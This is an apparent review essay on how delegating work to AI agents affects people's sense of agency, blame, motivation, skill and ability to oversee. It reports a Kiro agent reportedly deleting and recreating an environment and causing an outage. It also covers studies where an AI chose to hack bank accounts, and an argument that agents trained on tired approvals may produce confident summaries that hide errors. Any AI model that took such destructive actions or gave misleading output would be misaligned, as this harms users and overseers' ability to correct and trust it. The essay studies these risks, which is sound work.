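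The word "intentional" in "intentional binding" may be a mistake. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* reports that newer studies have found similar binding when people did not intend the action or its effect. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* cites research suggesting that binding depends on seeing one event as the cause of another. A shortened interval is therefore uncertain evidence of a sense of agency, and is more convincing when people's own ratings agree with it.

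### The choice and the button

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both measures. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the person or the computer had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to put it into effect. After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message reported whether this had resolved the conflict. Participants then estimated the delay between the button press and the message.

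The computer always detected the conflict, but the rest of the work varied.

| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three steps | Person | Person | Person |
| Choice only | Computer | Person | Person |
| Choice and setting | Computer | Computer | Person |
| All three steps | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Each person did nine trials at each level, then rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each increase in automation, the delay seemed longer to them and their ratings fell.

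When the computer took over only the choice of heading, the person still turned the wheel and pressed the button, but both measures of agency fell. Participants were judging the interval after the button press, so what happened before the press had affected how long that interval seemed. Berberian and colleagues conclude that selecting and planning an action contribute to the sense of agency, along with seeing its result. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes a similar result from another laboratory task, in which people felt the most agency when they could choose among many actions and the least when only one was available.

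A permission request resembles the level of automation at which the computer chose and set the heading and the person pressed the button. If the result carries over to agents, a user who approves every command may still not feel that the agent's actions are their own, even if they can stop it at any time.

The experiment has weaknesses besides its size. Full automation involved no button press, so people timed the delay from a light and a sound instead, which makes a comparison of the other three levels cleaner. The two measures correlated strongly within each person (−0.84 on average), but each correlation rests on only four levels. Both measures also changed steadily with automation, so they would have correlated strongly even if they measured different things.

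### Giving a computer an instruction

When people use agents, they give an instruction, the computer responds, and its response leads to an outcome. Didion and colleagues reduced this sequence to a few key presses in two online experiments.

In the first, 36 people pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. In some rounds, people pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated their choice. In others, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. Participants showed binding between their key press and the beep, but not between the voice and the square's movement. The result for the voice was inconclusive.

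The researchers suspected that the beep had interfered and that participants didn't care where a square moved. They recruited 50 people for the second experiment and analysed the results from 47. The voice now responded directly to the key press, and a ghost moved left or right to win or lose ten points. This time people showed binding between their key press and the voice, which suggests that they felt agency over the computer's immediate response. They showed none between the voice and the ghost's movement. Choosing the direction themselves made no detectable difference to either interval.

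People mostly rated themselves the cause of the ghost's movement when they had chosen its direction, but mostly did not when the computer had chosen it, even if the ghost won points. Didion and colleagues conclude that people judge themselves the cause when their instruction is specific and the outcome is meaningful. The ratings support the claim about specific instructions, but they cannot show whether a meaningful outcome is also necessary, because points were at stake in every round that people rated.

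The finding that people felt no agency over the outcome is also less certain than it sounds. Binding normally connects a person's own action to its effect, but the interval before the ghost moved was between two things the computer did. The researchers also used a regression to adjust the estimates for the length of the interval. The remaining errors average about zero over all the data, so if one of the two intervals seems short after this adjustment, the other will almost inevitably seem long. However, they report a similar pattern in the unadjusted estimates from the first experiment. The safer conclusion is that people felt less agency over the outcome than over the computer's response, not that they felt none.

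This pattern also occurs between people. In *Action and perception in social contexts*, the 2014 study on which Didion and colleagues based their first experiment, a leader's key press signalled a follower to press a key. The leader showed binding for the follower's action, but neither person showed it for the final effect.

### When help strengthens the feeling

More automation does not always weaken the sense of agency. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, asked 60 people to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar with a joystick. In most trials, the computer secretly corrected part of their error:

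*distance shown* = (1 − *a*) × distance produced by the person's own steering

Here *a* is the level of automation. If someone's steering put the cursor 100 pixels from the centre, the screen would show it 67 pixels away at 33% automation and 10 pixels away at 90%.

People felt more in control with 33% help than with no help. At 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, their ratings did not differ reliably from those without help, and at 95% and 100% they were lower. Ueda and colleagues suggest that people compare the result with what they expected from their own movements, so they can credit themselves with a somewhat better performance but not with a nearly perfect one.

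Participants moved the joystick throughout, and the computer improved the movements they were already making, roughly as a spelling checker helps a writer. An agent that writes the whole letter also makes decisions, as the computer did when it chose the aircraft's heading. The finding therefore does not mean that someone can hand over nine-tenths of a task and still feel that they did it.

More reliable help can weaken the feeling of having done something oneself. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) analysed results from 34 people who used the left and right arrow keys to avoid a cloud of moving dots. In some trials they chose the direction, and in others they had to follow the computer's choice. A sound followed each key press, and participants estimated the delay between the two.

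In half of the trials, the system displayed its confidence level. When it did, people underestimated the delay by an average of 184 milliseconds with the least reliable system and 121 milliseconds with the most reliable. Without the display, reliability made no clear difference. The researchers think that people put more effort into the task when they can see that the system is performing poorly, and that this effort strengthens the feeling of agency, but they did not measure effort directly. People also found the least reliable system less useful than the most reliable one, so a stronger sense of agency does not necessarily mean a better tool.

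Another of their results conflicts with the flight simulator result. When the system did not display its confidence, binding was stronger if the computer had chosen the direction (156 milliseconds) than if the person had (121 milliseconds). The results may differ because the sound gave no information about whether the choice was right, whereas the message in the simulator showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. The doubts about what binding measures may also explain the difference.

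### Whose choices the machine carries out

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots and to answer six questions about their sense of agency with each. They fitted a statistical model to the answers, which ran from 1 to 5:

*rating* = 3.37 − 0.87*A* − 2.00*T* + 0.98*AT*

*A* is 1 if the robot acts by itself and 0 if a person steers it. *T* is 1 if a third party programs or steers the robot and 0 if the user does. The last term accounts for robots where both *A* and *T* are 1.

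| Robot | *A* | *T* | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user steers it by remote control | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, then it acts by itself | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer programs it, then it acts by itself | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A hired operator steers it by remote control | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |

A third party's involvement reduced the sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy did. Once a third party was involved, it made almost no difference whether the robot acted by itself. But trust helped. The full model predicts that people who trust the hired operator would feel about as much agency as they would with a robot they had taught themselves.

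Most AI agents resemble the robot programmed by its manufacturer, since a company has trained the model and set its default behaviour. A user who writes standing instructions for an agent makes it somewhat more like the robot that users could teach, and may feel more agency as a result. But the survey is weak evidence for this, because its 21 participants were all aged 18 to 34, 18 of them were women, and they rated descriptions of robots they had never used. The teachable robot also came with a controller for taking over, which may explain part of its advantage.

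People wanted different amounts of control for different tasks. They were content to let a robot water the plants or fetch the post on its own, but they overwhelmingly preferred to steer it themselves when the task was preparing a snack for a child with allergies.

### Blame without control

A person who feels little agency over an outcome may still have to answer for it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the people who operate automated systems can similarly absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

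One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Shutting off the pumps made the accident much worse, but the operators were relying on a misleading display, and managers had ignored trouble with the plant's filters. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline.

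A similar dispute arose over Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report about an outage at the company's cloud business in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make some changes, and it reportedly determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" in configuring access controls, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer this explanation, but both accounts may be true. Someone may have given the agent too much access, which it then used in a way nobody expected.

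Experiments on blame give mixed support to Elish's argument. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,800 people scenarios in which a two-member team at a bank made a harmful mistake and it was unclear which member had caused it. Participants held a human worker 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI rather than a human, even when they imagined themselves as the worker. This seemed to be because they saw the AI as less autonomous.

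The scenarios in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) made it clear who had decided what. In them, a user worked with an AI that made money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how much the user and the AI were each to blame, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
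| The user asked for money and specified the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Observers blamed the user most when the user had specified the method, and put most of the blame on the AI when it had chosen the method. This is evidence against the idea that people always blame the nearest human. Similarly, participants in Didion and colleagues' study judged themselves the cause when they had specified the direction.

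The two sets of results are compatible if people blame the AI when they know it made the decision and blame the human when they don't know who did. If so, users of agents are in a poor position, because often their only evidence of which decisions the agent made is a long trace. But the scenarios also differ in other ways. Hacking is an obvious crime, and people may judge an agent differently for picking a bad fare. In interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), some people faulted users for vague prompts or for not shutting the AI down.

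Didion and colleagues recommend designs that make people stop and consider their responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions. This is reasonable if people can also change the outcome, but otherwise it makes them accept blame in advance. Ueda and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can feel in control even when a computer is correcting most of their errors. Pagliari and colleagues acknowledge that deliberately creating an illusion of control raises ethical questions, even if it keeps people engaged. An agent could produce such an illusion by asking its user about many small matters and settling the important ones itself. The user might then accept responsibility without the knowledge and control that Passi and Singh consider necessary for oversight.

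### From seconds to hours

Didion and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to personal agents. In their experiments, each interval lasted less than a second. The longest delay in the flight simulator was 2.25 seconds. The father waited 25 minutes, about 670 times as long.

Intentional binding is of no practical use over such a wait. In Didion and colleagues' second experiment, the shortening was about 42 milliseconds, and someone estimating a 25-minute wait could easily be wrong by several minutes. Even a small change in delay can alter the result. In the flight simulator, automation clearly affected people's estimates at delays of 1.5 and 2.25 seconds but not at 0.75. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window that depends on the task, but their data give no reason to expect a window as long as an agent's run.

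A longer delay may not weaken the sense of agency further. Ueda and colleagues speculate that people steering something slow, such as a tanker, might keep their sense of agency at higher levels of automation because they cannot predict the result well enough to notice that it is not their own work. For the same reason, people who cannot predict what an AI agent will do might feel that its work is their own.

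The finding most likely to carry over is that people feel, and judge, that they are less the cause of an outcome when something else makes the choices. It appeared in ratings of the aircraft manoeuvre and the ghost's movement as well as in binding. There is also some evidence from everyday work. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one recent task with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. People tended to disown work when they had only approved the AI's suggestions. One said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge."

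Making the choices seemed to matter more than being able to do the work. When asked whether they could have done the task without AI, 42% of respondents answered "definitely yes" for the task that felt like their own, compared with 63% for the other task. Some had written children's books and used AI for illustrations they could not have drawn. The survey had only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy users of AI, and it covered chatbots as well as agents. It measured ownership, the feeling that a result is "mine", which *Vibe Interventions* (2026) distinguishes from the feeling of controlling one's actions. Someone can feel that a book is theirs without feeling that they controlled how the AI drew the pictures.

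Participants in the experiments also knew whether they or the computer had picked a direction, whereas an agent's user may never learn of most of the dozens of choices it makes in a run. The father might judge himself the author of the trip because he does not know that the agent gave up the right to change the flight. He might revise that judgement when he tries to move the flight and reads the conditions.

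Pu and colleagues come closest to measuring the feeling of having done the work oneself when using working agents. Their participants felt more involved in what the AI was doing when they had Sidecar, which pointed out decisions the AI had made without being asked. But feeling involved is not the same as feeling that one caused the result, and Sidecar's other features may have contributed.

A better test would give people a real 20-minute task and vary only who makes the important choices, keeping the finished result the same. Researchers could ask participants how much they caused the result, both when it arrives and a week later. They could also plant an error in the result to see whether people who consider the work their own try harder to find and correct the mistake.

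## Meaning, motivation and skill when work becomes supervision

People sometimes want to do a task as well as have the result. If the father enjoys comparing hotels, an agent that books the trip takes away part of the fun. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of various tasks they would hand over to an agent. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks, one chosen at random from each of nine areas of life, on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it).

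The average answer was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37). It was 1.96 for professional work, 1.93 for creative work and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. People chose "the entire amount" in 15% of their answers and "none" in 16%.

Participants also rated how worried they would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could do the task. Each extra point of worry, on a five-point scale, went with 0.08 points less delegation after the researchers adjusted for other factors, while each extra point of trust in the agent went with 0.47 points more. Someone extremely worried would therefore delegate about 0.3 points less than someone not worried at all, while a four-point increase in trust would go with about 1.9 points more delegation. Fulfilment may matter more for writing songs than for paying bills, but the study did not test this.

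Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". However, people explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or decide in only 8.8% of the written answers, perhaps because many took their right to refuse for granted. Far more asked for help and suggestions (66%) or for the AI to do the task itself (48%), and some asked for both.

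### Handing over pointless tasks

People most want to get rid of work tasks they find pointless. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) collected 620 ratings of 171 tasks from 202 American workers who knew those tasks well. They used five questions, based on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", to measure whether a task felt pointless, unnecessary, unconnected to the organisation's goals, embarrassing to explain or done only for appearances. The same person could feel differently about two parts of one job. For example, one nurse found great purpose in ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests, but less in recording patients' vital signs.

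When a task's pointlessness score was one standard deviation higher, workers' desire to hand it to an AI was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48). They also rated the need for their own involvement 0.22 points lower (0.13 to 0.30). For these tasks they preferred an agent that was fast, simple and decisive, and cared less about whether it could explain itself.

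Ghia and colleagues take this as a sign that such tasks suit agents, because workers want to delegate them and expect them to need little oversight. But a task can feel pointless to the worker and still matter to someone else. Processing loan applications was among the tasks that scored high, and an applicant could lose a house because of a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that tasks like these may serve compliance or accountability. If workers delegate these tasks first and check them least, errors may go unnoticed longest in this kind of work.

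Both surveys asked people to suppose that an AI could do the task completely, so they left out the checking that becomes the person's job after delegation. The nurse might be glad to stop recording vital signs, then find that checking an agent's records is even duller. People also think of some objections only after they delegate, as with the delegation regret that Pochampally and colleagues described. The surveys are good evidence of what people hope to keep, but they can't show whether people who delegate the rest will be happier.

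### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of supervision as a regular duty. It followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course in which 159 students used an AI chatbot as a learning assistant. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write what the chatbot should have done differently. The tutors reviewed conversations afterwards instead of steering the chatbot, but many people who work with agents also spend their time reading records of what an AI has done.

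The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. They looked for five qualities of good oversight work: stimulation, mastery, autonomy, relatedness and a tolerable workload. Autonomy and workload were mostly fine, since tutors could review in their own way and the hours were manageable. There were problems with stimulation, mastery and relatedness.

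*Stimulation* was low because the conversations were so alike. Tutors called the work "tedious" and "like a chore". One did not mind the time it took but felt it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. But another tutor got "a dopamine hit" from correcting the assistant's misbehaviour, and a third used the conversations to reflect on how they helped their own students.

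*Mastery* is the sense of being good at the work and knowing what it achieves. Tutors did not know whether their comments had any effect. For the first two months they had none, because the lecturer wanted to check the comments' quality before letting them affect students. The tutors also had no shared idea of how the assistant should behave. One realised they had seen a problem in one chat and its opposite in another. Between weeks five and nine, only one tutor's mastery rating rose with practice.

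*Relatedness* is connection with other people. Tutors knew students personally in class but saw only anonymous conversations when reviewing. One said this left the impression that tutors "don't actually care" about the students.

In week nine the researchers made six changes.

| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose chats by criteria such as length | Valued the control and found more interesting chats |
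| Peer sharing | Let tutors show each other a chat and comment on it | Described "a sense of community" |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their reviews | Welcomed it but wanted comments sooner and more often |
| Updated assistant | Changed the assistant's instructions to reflect tutors' comments | Liked seeing an effect but wanted continual updates |
| Student messages | Let tutors send a student a correction | Found it more direct, but students could not reply |
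| Save for later | Stored a chat for another time | Discussed it little; one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |

Seven of the eight tutors then gave higher ratings for mastery. All but one rated relatedness the same or lower, although they had praised the sharing feature. Faas and colleagues suggest that sharing made tutors notice how little contact the work otherwise offered. That is possible, but eight people tried six changes at once, for about three weeks at the end of term, so many things could explain either result. The questionnaires also showed no clear difference in stimulation between reviewing and ordinary tutoring, which is odd given the complaints in the workshops.

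The researchers argue that better software could not solve the whole problem. It can show tutors where they disagree, but somebody in charge has to decide what a good answer looks like. Software also can't make a tutor's work matter if nobody acts on it.

A person who delegates their own task has some advantages over these tutors. The father knows what the trip is for and will see how it turns out. But an employee who reviews output from agents that another department set up is in much the same position as the tutors.

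Supervision can also keep people close to the work they care about. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a 2025 trial in British classrooms in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, an AI tutor from Google. Three of the five tutors interviewed said that supervising it had helped them develop professionally. The tutors also had to draw on their own understanding of the students to add social and emotional nuance. That contact with students may be why they enjoyed the job more than the statistics tutors did, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

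### Motivation after using a chatbot

The best-known result on motivation comes from four experiments with more than 3,500 people, which Suqing Wu and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. They also wrote an account for managers (American Association for Physician Leadership, *Research*). Participants did short professional tasks, such as drafting an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a second one without it (Fortune, 2025).

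When the people who had used AI moved to the unaided task, their intrinsic motivation (wanting to do something for its own sake) fell by 11% on average, and their boredom rose by 20%. Both measures stayed fairly steady among people who had worked without AI throughout. The AI-assisted work was often better. Performance reviews, for example, were longer and more analytical.

People were bored when they had to work alone after using AI, not while they were using it. Suqing Wu and colleagues think that AI removes the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most interesting, and that solo work then feels flat. People felt less in control while using AI. They felt in control again when they worked alone, but they didn't enjoy the work more.

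These experiments used short chatbot sessions, and nobody in them supervised an agent for a whole day. If the effect carries over to agents, it would mostly apply to the work the agent leaves for the person. Someone who delegates all morning might find the afternoon's unaided work more tedious than before.

### Keeping the ideas and handing over the drafting

Delegation can also be satisfying if the person keeps the right part of the job. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026), 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story alone and another the next day with ChatGPT 3.5, an old model. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working on the second story.

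| Group | Ideas and outline | Drafting and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Human confirmation | AI, with the student approving | AI, with the student approving |
| Human creativity | Student alone | AI, with the student approving |
| Copilot | Student and AI together | Student and AI together |

Students who only approved the AI's work were less satisfied than those in the other two groups. Their stories were also worse. The change in quality from their first story to their second was 0.43 points lower than the copilot group's on a seven-point scale. All three groups took about the same amount of time.

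The human creativity group most closely resembles people who plan a job carefully and then give it to an agent. These students wrote none of the final text from scratch, yet they avoided the loss of satisfaction. This fits Wei and colleagues' findings on ownership.

The experiment probably exaggerates the contrast, because students in the confirmation group were not allowed to contribute ideas, whereas a real user who disliked a plot would change it. Ideas also matter more in fiction than in tasks such as converting a spreadsheet. But the result gives some support to people who say that delegation frees them for design and judgement, and they may well be right as long as the agent leaves the design to them.

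The results of employee surveys are less clear. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to greater engagement, partly because people found the work meaningful and felt more able to be creative. *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout* uses two rounds of surveys and links AI use to later burnout through a loss of intrinsic motivation. Both findings are associations, and both studies cover workplace AI in general, so employees may have been using it for quite different things. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which people found work more meaningful when they took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome. Differences in how much employees did so could explain some of the disagreement.

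Pride has received less attention. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Charlotte Kobiella and colleagues, also about a chatbot, in which young professionals felt that ChatGPT undermined their sense of accomplishment when it removed the challenge and authorship from their work. Most of the evidence on coding agents is anecdotal. Mitchell and colleagues quote one description of supervising them as "stultifying" and one complaint about having to "babysit the outputs". People who enjoy the work may have less reason to write about it, so these accounts can't show how common boredom is.

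### How using agents could weaken oversight

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise become less able to do it well. If they are right, boredom is a more serious problem.

The argument, which extends Bainbridge's point about automation, is that delegating work to an agent can weaken the abilities a person needs to oversee it. These are knowing the subject, following what the agent is doing and thinking critically about it. People keep these abilities by using them, for example when they look for evidence or weigh one explanation against another. When an agent does more of this work, its user gets less practice. Experts may get rusty, and beginners may never learn the subject well enough to judge the agent's work. The person still has to step in during rare or difficult cases, when these abilities matter most.

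Mitchell and colleagues describe a further risk, though they do not show that it has happened. Developers often train AI models on people's approval, and a tired or inexpert user may approve an answer because it is fluent. Training on such approvals could make agents produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make mistakes even harder for users to notice.

The slogan overstates the evidence because it equates using an agent with overseeing one. A person who questions each step of an agent's analysis is practising judgement, while one who accepts the result without looking gets almost no practice. Most of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite concern people who used AI to do a task, which is closer to accepting the result without looking. One found weaker connectivity between brain regions when people wrote essays with a language model. That may only mean they did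 less of the writing, and it does not show that they later wrote worse without help.

### Learning to program with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the part of the argument about learning. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

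The people who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives the gap as 17%. The effect was fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations, and people with AI scored lower at every level of programming experience. They were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The quiz covered concepts, reading code and finding errors, which are the skills a person needs to supervise code. The gap was largest for finding errors. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how Trio fails.

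Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions first, then left the code to AI | 4 | 35% | 22 |
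| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The two people at the top also had the AI write their code, but they then asked about it. This suggests that people can still learn when they delegate the writing, if they make an effort to understand the result. But the groups are tiny, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that only the overall comparison shows cause and effect. People chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

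Both groups enjoyed the tasks, so enjoyment is a poor guide to how much someone is learning. But people without AI reported learning more, which matches their scores.

Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, because an agent's user can spend less time working out what to ask. That is a reasonable guess, but they tested only a chat assistant. They also told participants to finish as fast as possible, which may have discouraged the AI group from stopping to learn.

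### Explanations and solutions

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several other experiments, which show that AI can help or harm learning. In a study of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gains came mostly from people who had asked the assistant to explain things. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

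In another set of trials, with 1,222 people in total, AI improved immediate performance but lowered people's later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The decline was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In a smaller study by Fan and colleagues, people wrote better essays with ChatGPT, but there was no detectable difference in what they had learned.

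These results suggest that AI's effect on skill depends on how people use it. People seem to learn less when the AI does the thinking for them, and may learn more when it explains. This is a concern for delegation because people mostly use agents to get a finished result. But people again chose how to use the AI in these studies, so the difference in learning could partly reflect differences between those who asked for explanations and those who asked for solutions.

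In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Weaker players may have been more likely to want help, which could explain some of the difference. A more useful finding for employers is that people's performance with AI overestimated how well they would do alone, so a manager who looks only at finished work could easily miss a loss of skill.

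None of these experiments tests whether experienced people lose skills they already have. They lasted from under an hour to about a week and mostly measured how much people learned. Some experts worry about this, including the programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' study who felt their coding was getting rusty. To find out whether they are right, researchers would have to follow people for months and test them regularly without an agent.

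### Whether people learn to supervise instead

Some loss of skill may not matter. Shen and Tamkin note that accounting software let professionals stop doing raw calculations and work on better bookkeeping and tax strategies. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because programmers can fix syntax errors with a quick search or a question to an AI. A person who delegates may need to be better at setting limits and deciding what to check, but can forget a few commands without much harm.

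Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, they argue, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise and keep track of. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be slow, but they don't show that people can't learn to supervise agents.

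There is some evidence that people can build skills while supervising AI. Long and colleagues' interviewees had worked out their own ways of dividing tasks between agents and keeping logs. The British tutors felt that supervising an AI had taught them something about teaching. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people found many more silent defects after learning that some of their earlier programs had failed.

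But time spent with agents does not seem to be enough without such feedback. Frequent delegators in that experiment had no clear advantage, and the statistics tutors' sense of mastery did not grow with practice until they could see some effect of their reviews.

Supervisory skills may also depend on the skills of doing the work. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people seem to have learned to find errors by struggling with them. The biologists caught the agent's fruit-fly shortcut because they knew the proper method. A supervisor who has never done the work can still ask good questions but may not recognize a suspicious answer.

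### Practice without the agent

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers have people regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also suggest rotating staff between assisted and unassisted work, enforcing breaks, and training people to notice when their attention is slipping. Software could help by letting users decide whether and when to see the AI's output, so they can try the problem first. Mitchell and colleagues don't test these remedies.

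Regular practice makes sense, but nobody has established how much an agent's user needs. A programmer might need to write a whole feature every month, or might only need to debug one by hand now and then. The results on finding errors suggest that practice should include some difficulty, since an exercise that goes smoothly teaches little about how things fail. Practice also takes time away from the work the agent was supposed to speed up.

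Rotation may also reduce motivation. If Suqing Wu and colleagues are right, unaided work feels more boring just after people have used AI, which is when they would be doing it in a rotation. In their American Association for Physician Leadership article, they advise starting the day with demanding solo work and leaving AI-assisted tasks until later, but they did not test that order. Practice sessions might also feel less like a chore if people spent them on the parts of the job they would have liked to keep.

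*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) tested a related idea with a simpler form of AI. Participants received an explanation from the AI but no recommendation, so they had to make the decision themselves. They learned more than people who got only minimal feedback on their own decisions, and a repeat of the experiment found the same result. An agent could do something similar by presenting the evidence about two fares and letting the user choose, at least for decisions the user wants to stay good at.

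*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that metacognitive feedback, which makes people more aware of their own thinking, reduced how much thinking they handed over to a language-model assistant. That is encouraging, but handing over less is only a step towards keeping a skill. To show that a remedy protects oversight, researchers would also need to test whether people who had practised caught more of an agent's errors several months later.
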